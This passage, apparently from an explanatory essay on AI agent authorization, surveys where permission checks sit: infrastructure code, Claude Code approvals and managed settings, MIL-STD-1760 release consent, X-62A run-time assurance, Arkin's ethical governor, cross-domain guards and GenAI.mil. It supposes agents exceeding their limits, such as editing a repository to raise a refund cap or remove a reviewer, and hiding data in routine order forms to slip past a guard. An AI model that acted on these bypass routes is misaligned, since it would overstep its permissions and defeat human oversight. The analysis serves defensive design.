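A company may also keep its rules in its infrastructure code, the text files that describe its servers, networks and permissions. Suppose the shop keeps its $500 refund rule in such a file, and an automatic process updates the gateway whenever someone changes the main branch. The refund agent can't change the gateway. But if a coding agent at the shop can change the main branch, it can raise the limit to $50,000, and the automatic process will install the new rule using its own valid credentials.

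The shop could let the coding agent write only to a separate branch and require a person to approve the merge. It would also need to protect the file that defines this requirement, since the agent could otherwise edit the file and remove the reviewer. The reviewer would still have to notice a changed number among hundreds of other changes, so the shop might do better to keep permission files in a separate repository that the agent can't write to.

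When a Claude Code user answers a prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code may save a rule that applies to later sessions in the same repository. A rule that allows a command also approves running it outside the sandbox if it fails inside. Someone who wanted to stop a prompt about a harmless test may not realise they have also allowed it to run outside the sandbox.

Shah and Kathrotia argue that the harness should keep active approvals and its audit log in a separate store that the agent can't modify. An agent can normally change its working files and long-term memory, and restoring an earlier state can erase part of the conversation's history. If approvals were stored in any of those places, the agent could create or restore one by accident.

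Mellafe Zuvic goes further and says that no part of a policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly or before the agent starts. This would rule out AgentCore's feature for drafting Cedar rules from English. He worries that text that corrupts the agent's request could also corrupt the rule used to check it. Banning all model-written rules seems stricter than this concern requires. If the drafting model reads only the administrator's description, an attacker has no obvious way to influence the rule, and the main danger is an ordinary mistake. His concern does apply when the same agent reads customers' emails and proposes changes to its own permissions.

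People make mistakes with policies too. Shivakumar and colleagues describe a task in which an agent may delete object A once and object B once. The policy has two permissions, and the monitor uses the first one that fits:

| | First permission | Second permission |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | Delete B once | Delete A once |
| New policy | Delete A or B once | Delete A once |

The new policy can break a task that used to work, even though it looks more generous. If the agent deletes A first, the monitor uses up the first permission and has none left for B. The agent can also delete A twice, using a different permission each time, which the old policy didn't allow.

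Agenra can check, before a new policy takes effect, whether every sequence of actions the old policy permitted will still work. The researchers tested it on 51 policy changes they had written. It certified all 21 that kept every permitted sequence working and none of the 30 that didn't. A certified change can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sending Alice's report from one to two keeps every old sequence working, so Agenra certifies it, but the agent can then send the report twice.

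A correct rule can also fail to reach the agent. An employer may have managed settings both on Anthropic's servers and on its employees' computers. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, Claude Code normally uses only the highest-ranked source that contains any policy, apart from a few settings, and does not warn about the sources it skips. An administrator who adds one minor setting on Anthropic's servers could therefore switch off most of the rules already installed on the company's laptops. A status command shows which source is in use, and a newer option combines the sources.

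Moving the agent to another machine can also stop an employer's settings from applying to it. Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's computers don't read the settings on a developer's laptop. Cowork, a part of Anthropic's desktop app that runs on Claude Code, can run in a full virtual machine, where neither the laptop's managed settings nor those from Anthropic's admin console apply. An employer that chooses the virtual machine for better isolation may stop enforcing those settings without noticing.

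### An agent the owner never deployed

Whoever runs the agent controls all these settings, and may have no connection with the owner of the resource. In 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The operator of a public website may never have deployed an agent. It can't turn on a sandbox on someone else's computer or send another company's agent through its own gateway, so it can rely only on the checks on its own servers.

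An owner in this position can make sure that an outsider can't alter its server or its permission records, and can put the same check on every route to the data. But it can't find out which credentials an unknown agent holds. If a patient has given an agent their own password, the portal would receive a genuine login and might have no way to tell the agent from the patient, just as Railway couldn't tell Crane from his agent.

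Some agents identify themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* records whether an agent signs its web requests cryptographically or uses published network addresses, and whether it obeys robots.txt, a file in which a website asks automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. A signature can help a website's owner give a known agent less access than a person. But agents can ignore robots.txt, and an unsigned request doesn't necessarily come from a person, so a portal that restricts only the agents that identify themselves would leave the others unrestricted.

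The owner therefore has to set limits that are acceptable for any caller. A health portal could let each account read only its own records, ask for fresh proof of identity before showing the most sensitive ones, and limit how many records anyone can request in an hour. These limits would inconvenience some legitimate users, such as a clinic that needs many records at once. A delay like Railway's would help if an agent changed a patient's bank details, but not after the portal had sent out a medical record.

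## Where does the check sit in weapons and military networks?

Like the health portal, a missile under an aircraft's wing can't distinguish a pilot's order to fire from a program's. Many American weapons connect to their aircraft using MIL-STD-1760, a military standard for the electrical connection between an aircraft and its "stores" (the bombs, missiles and other devices that hang from it). The store itself applies a simple check to the orders it receives over this connection.

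### The message and the consent wire

An aircraft sends orders to a store, such as a missile, as messages on a digital data bus. A separate wire in the same connector carries a signal called release consent. For example, a missile that uses release consent should obey an order to ignite its rocket motor only while the voltage on that wire is high. *Design Principles and Practices for Implementation of MIL-STD-1760 in Aircraft and Stores* (1987), LTV Missiles and Electronics Group's guide to an early edition of the standard, stresses that consent is not a firing signal. If the voltage rises and no message arrives, the missile should do nothing.

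The aircraft supplies both signals through its stores management system, the equipment that monitors and controls its weapons. It gives consent by putting at least 19 volts on the wire at its own connector, and withholds consent by keeping the voltage at 1.5 or below. When the aircraft withholds consent, the store should reject any message that needs it.

The aircraft has to raise the voltage at least 20 milliseconds before it sends the order. After lowering the voltage, it must allow for the store acting on orders for another 20 milliseconds. An order that arrives 10 milliseconds after the aircraft withdraws consent could still ignite the motor. Santos-Grueiro's reservations had the same weakness, though they could last much longer after an approval ended.

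Consent is only one of several conditions for a warhead to explode. In LTV's example, the aircraft sends a missile a message that enables arming. The missile checks that the message has no errors, that consent is on and that its own systems are working. It then unlocks a sensor that responds to acceleration. A mechanism completes the explosive train, the chain of charges that sets off the warhead, only after the missile has launched and accelerated for a set time. A false message therefore can't arm the warhead while the missile is attached to the aircraft.

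The edition that LTV Missiles and Electronics Group describes doesn't require a store to use release consent. It also doesn't list the orders that need consent, so the designers of each aircraft and weapon have to agree on a list. LTV suggests including orders to ignite a rocket motor, fire a gun, begin arming or switch on a battery that can't be switched off again. If the designers leave an order off the list, the store can carry it out without release consent.

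A store also can't stop its rack from dropping it. To jettison a bomb unarmed in an emergency, the aircraft signals the rack directly, without using the MIL-STD-1760 connection. The rack therefore needs its own check, and *MIL-STD-2088B*, the standard for bomb racks, describes a safety interlock with safe and armed positions. Arming the interlock doesn't open the latches. The interlock must also be able to return to safe when release is no longer intended or when the rack loses power.

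### Could one program supply both signals?

The consent wire carries a steady voltage with no code in it, so the store would respond the same way whether a person pressed a switch or a program closed a relay. The wire protects well against a garbled message or a fault on the bus, but much less well against someone who controls the aircraft's computers. By the earlier distinction, it is mostly a safety device, whereas a PAL is a security device.

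Whether software could supply both signals depends on the wiring behind the aircraft's connector. LTV's sample circuits switch the voltage with a relay or a transistor, and a computer can operate either. If the same computer composes the firing message and operates the relay, a program that controls it can supply both signals. An aircraft designer could prevent this by running the consent circuit through a switch that only the crew can move. Both designs would produce the same voltages at the connector, so inspecting the connector alone would not distinguish them.

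Racks that carry several missiles make the check more complicated. In one of LTV's circuits, the rack gives consent to individual missiles according to messages it receives on the bus. LTV recommends that these messages also require consent from the aircraft, so that a program with access only to the bus couldn't start the process. But the pilot's consent covers the whole rack, much as PocketOS's token covered a whole account. If the pilot gives consent to fire missile A, a program that controls the bus could presumably pass that consent to missile B and fire it instead.

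A switch could also go on one of the connector's power supplies, which the standard reserves for functions that could be dangerous. The aircraft may turn this supply on only when it has determined that doing so is safe. If the supply powers a weapon's firing circuit, a crew member who controls the supply could stop the weapon from firing even when one program controls both the bus and the consent wire.

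On an uncrewed aircraft, a person has to give consent by radio, so the consent circuit would need its own receiver and its own way of verifying the sender. If the receiver passed its messages to the flight computer, which then operated the relay, the software would again control both signals. The designer would also have to decide what happens if the radio link fails, and the obvious choice for a weapon is to withdraw consent.

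### Overriding a pilot made of software

A missile can reject an order by doing nothing, but if a monitor stopped the program flying an aircraft in a steep dive, the aircraft would hit the ground. An aircraft needs a monitor that can insert its own actions, and run-time assurance is a method for building one. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify flies the aircraft, while a simpler system watches for danger and takes over when necessary.

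Fighter aircraft already have a similar check on human pilots, who can lose consciousness in hard turns. The automatic ground collision avoidance system compares the aircraft's path with the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a more general system called Guardrails. It needs a model of how the aircraft moves, a set of limits, and a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight. It repeatedly calculates what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began now:

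h_I(x) = min{ h_b(φ_b(T, x)), min over 0 ≤ θ ≤ T of h(φ_b(θ, x)) }

Here *x* is the aircraft's present state, including its position and speed, and φ_b(θ, x) is its predicted state after θ seconds of the backup manoeuvre. The function *h* measures how far the aircraft is inside its limits. At the end of the *T*-second prediction, *h_b* measures whether the aircraft has reached a condition that the backup can maintain indefinitely. If *h_I* is zero or more, the aircraft can still recover without breaking a limit.

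Suppose the lowest permitted altitude is 10,000 feet and an aircraft is diving through 12,000. If the aircraft would lose another 1,500 feet while pulling up, it would level out at 10,500, a margin of 500 feet. At 11,600 feet in the same dive, the margin would be 100 feet. A monitor that checked only the current altitude would not detect a problem until the aircraft passed 10,000 feet, too late to keep it above the limit.

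Many older systems wait until the margin is nearly gone and then switch entirely to the backup. Guardrails blends the pilot's commands with the backup's, using a weight λ. When λ is 0, the pilot's command passes through unchanged, and when it is 1, the backup's command replaces it. λ rises as the aircraft approaches a limit, so the pilot loses control gradually and keeps some of it for longer. This suits aircraft that have to manoeuvre close to their limits, where an abrupt takeover could ruin the manoeuvre.

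The US Air Force Test Pilot School flew Guardrails on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. In 14 tests over five flights, Guardrails enforced limits on altitude, acceleration and the area where the aircraft could fly. The aircraft stayed within the limits every time, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. This was a good test of the check against a human attacker, but the evidence for a learned controller comes from earlier work in simulation. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a related system steered a simulated X-62A away from another aircraft while a neural network was flying.

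### How the X-62A bounded its AI pilots

AI systems have also flown the real X-62A, with an older safeguard, a safety pilot on board who could take control. In December 2022, software from a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, flew it against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems, though the aircraft behaved somewhat differently from the simulations. In later flights, the AI flew against an F-16 flown by a human.

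According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the X-62A's system of "safety trips" monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft gets close to one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Engineers had proved the system in the late 1990s, and it didn't change when the aircraft got new computers for machine learning in 2022. The trips therefore didn't depend on anyone understanding the neural networks.

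There were also rules for ending a practice fight, such as a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, according to *Autonomy for the World* by Shield AI, which supplied some of the software. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports that the safety pilots could disengage the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights. That is encouraging about the AI, but it is little evidence of how well disengaging it would have worked in an emergency.

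Testers can examine the check separately by replacing the AI with a program written to misbehave. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis for planned flights with two aircraft in formation, includes such tests for collision avoidance and the flight-area boundary. A well-behaved neural network might never approach either limit, so flying it for many hours could leave the check almost untested.

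The X-62A does fairly well on the four tests from the last section, largely because its AI had so little access. The AI could propose movements of the aircraft, but it didn't need a command line or permission to edit the safety system. A coding agent on the same computers would probably do worse because it would need more access.

The arrangement is harder to copy in a weapon. When the X-62A's trips disconnect the AI, a person in the cockpit takes over, but an uncrewed aircraft needs an automatic backup good enough to fly it home or at least keep it out of danger. The limits also cover only how and where the aircraft flies, so an AI could stay within all 200 of them while attacking the wrong target. The weapons in the 2022 flights were simulated, so those flights provide no evidence about a check on using real ones.

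### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a check on the attack itself. His "ethical governor", described in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, sits between the part of a robot's software that proposes an action and the parts that carry it out. It compares each proposed attack with rules drawn from the laws of war and the mission's orders.

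Some of these rules forbid attacks, such as a ban on firing at a hospital. Others establish an obligation to attack, such as an order to engage a particular kind of enemy vehicle. If *F* is the set of prohibitions and *O* the set of obligations, the governor allows the robot to fire only under this condition:

(∀f ∈ F: the attack respects f) ∧ (∃o ∈ O: the attack fulfils o)

By default the robot may not fire, just as Cedar denies any request at the shop's gateway that no rule permits. It may fire on an enemy tank in open country if its orders cover such tanks. If the tank is parked beside a hospital and the attack would hit the building, a prohibition applies and the governor withholds permission.

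The governor checks much more than a consent wire or a flight limit does, but it relies on the robot's own perception for the facts. If the robot mistakes a farm lorry for a tank, the governor will apply the rules for tanks to the lorry. The shop's gateway had the same problem when the model supplied the order date. Better rules wouldn't help, because the error occurs before the rules are applied.

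The governor's location is a separate weakness. Arkin designed it as part of the robot's control architecture, so it works only if the robot's other software cannot change it or reach the weapon by another route. That assumption may be reasonable for a robot with fixed programs, but it would be unsafe for an agent that writes and runs its own code, for the same reason that ScopeGate was unsafe in a shared process.

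A designer could combine the governor with release consent by running it on a separate computer that controls the consent wire. The main software could then propose an attack but couldn't fire without the governor's approval. This would put the check in the right place, but the governor could still approve an attack on a misidentified lorry. To catch that error, it would need its own sensors or a person who could examine the target.

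### Guards between networks

Military networks have long had checks that ordinary users can't reach. A cross-domain guard is a machine between two networks with different classifications, such as a secret network and an unclassified one. It lets only approved kinds of message cross and inspects their contents. Modern guards automate more of the work that the ACCAT Guard left to a human officer, for instance by checking that every field in a message has the expected format and that the message has the right classification label.

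The US National Security Agency's Raise the Bar programme requires these products to use filters that are redundant, always invoked, independently implemented and impossible to bypass. The second and fourth requirements are close to Anderson's demand for a check on every access. Redundancy addresses a problem he left open, what to do when a filter is too complicated to verify. If two teams write separate filters, an attacker needs a message that gets past both.

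A guard would stop an agent on the secret network from emailing a secret document to an outside address. It needs no information about the agent, because the only path between the networks runs through the guard. But it is much worse at detecting secrets inside an acceptable message. An agent could hide a few digits in the supply quantities on a routine order form, and each number would have the right format. Rushby's filing clerk exploited the same weakness. Some organisations avoid the problem in one direction with a data diode, hardware that physically lets data flow only one way.

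Guards also protect only the boundary. An agent can delete records on the secret network without sending anything across that boundary, so the databases inside need their own checks.

### Zero trust, from offices to machinery

The Defense Department's *Zero Trust Strategy*, published in November 2022, is meant to provide those inner checks. It sets out 152 activities, such as listing every user and device, refusing access by default and setting up central policy decision points. The department's components are supposed to complete 91 of them, the "target level", by the end of September 2027. The other 61 make up an advanced level for later.

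The strategy covers people as well as software accounts, which it classes as "non-person entities". This lets the department give an agent its own identity and permissions, which helps only if the agent uses that identity instead of its owner's login.

In November 2025 the department issued separate guidance for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, generators and fuel systems. Security rules for office computers don't suit these systems well. A controller may be decades old and unable to verify a signed token, so the check has to go in a gateway in front of it. Engineers also can't let a security check interrupt a process that is dangerous to stop.

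Both problems are more severe in weapon systems, because a missile may stay in service for decades and has to respond within milliseconds in places with no network connection. Older weapons are also far from zero trust. For release consent, the store accepts the right voltage from whatever supplies it, because the standard's designers trusted the aircraft. Replacing that voltage with a signed message would let a weapon verify who gave consent, but every aircraft that carries the weapon would need a way to obtain and protect the signing key.

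### Agents on GenAI.mil

The Defense Department gives its staff access to commercial AI models through a website called GenAI.mil. The site began with Google's Gemini, and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported the addition of Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August. The Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

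Users can also build their own agents. ExecutiveGov's *Google Adds Agent Designer to Gemini for Government* describes a tool that lets staff create an agent by explaining in ordinary language what it should do. The examples are office chores, such as summarising action items and drafting award nominations. Unclassified work can still involve sensitive data, since the Navy has approved the platform for controlled unclassified information, which is government data that is neither secret nor public.

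The number of agents is large but uncertain. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the platform had almost 1.7 million users by July. That month, *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) quoted the department's chief AI officer as counting more than 100,000 custom agents. *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Defense One page sponsored by Google, claims more than half a million. The higher figure may be more recent, or it may include agents that people built and never used again. Neither count shows how many agents can change a record or send a message.

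It matters more whose permissions these agents use, which isn't clear from the public announcements. Suppose a personnel officer builds an agent that answers questions from staff files and shares it with her unit. If the agent uses the permissions of whoever asks the question, a clerk gets only the files he could already open. If it uses the officer's permissions, it becomes a confused deputy, and the clerk can read everyone's records by asking for them. If the agent has its own account, the risk depends on what that account can reach.

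It is also unclear where an unauthorized request would be blocked. The personnel database might check each request, Google's software might filter it first, or the agent's written instructions might be the only limit. Security testing of the model or the website doesn't settle this, because the answer depends on how each agent connects to each database.

The chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, wants to extend GenAI.mil to higher classification levels. The department is also testing agents on the paperwork for an "authority to operate", the approval a program needs before it can run on a military network. Stanley argues that AI could write many of the compliance documents that people now type. This work is close to policy administration. An agent that drafts the evidence for an approval can't grant it, but if the responsible official signs without checking, the agent's mistakes could put unsafe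 software on the network.

Much less is public about command systems. The best known, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines images and other intelligence to help military staff find targets and match them with weapons. Officials have said that people make the decisions about targets, but very different software could support that procedure. In one design, the unit that fires would reject any order without a signed approval from an authorized officer. In another, the approval would be a button on a screen, and any program with access to the system could send the same order without it. No public technical description seems to show which design is closer to how Maven or comparable systems work.

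### What the rules require

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 edition requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might do this without approving every shot, by choosing the area, time and type of target before launching a weapon that selects individual targets on its own.

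The directive does require designers to provide suitable safety features, protection against tampering and cybersecurity. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the limits its operators intended must end it or request more human input. Certain uncrewed weapons must not select new targets by themselves if they lose contact with their operators. Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

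None of these duties requires authorization to sit outside the AI component. Consider two drones that each ask an operator before firing. In the first, the operator's approval closes a consent circuit that the AI can't reach. In the second, the AI program asks the question, reads the answer and fires the weapon itself. Both give the operator a chance to use judgment, but only the first can enforce a refusal if the program malfunctions or an attacker takes it over. A strict reviewer might reject the second drone for poor protection against tampering, but that would be the reviewer's interpretation of a general requirement.

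A consent circuit could work perfectly while a tired operator approves every request within two seconds. The hardware would then prove only that a person pressed the switch, not that the person considered the target.

The directive also doesn't cover autonomous cyber capabilities, such as agents that attack computer networks. It doesn't cover office agents like those on GenAI.mil either, because they aren't weapons.

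Congress has mostly asked for information. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the department to notify Congress when it changes the directive, and the act for 2025 requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2025 act also includes a statement of policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". These provisions don't specify what hardware or software should stop a system from proceeding when the human action is missing. PALs partly do this for nuclear weapons by checking a code, but they don't check whether a human entered it.
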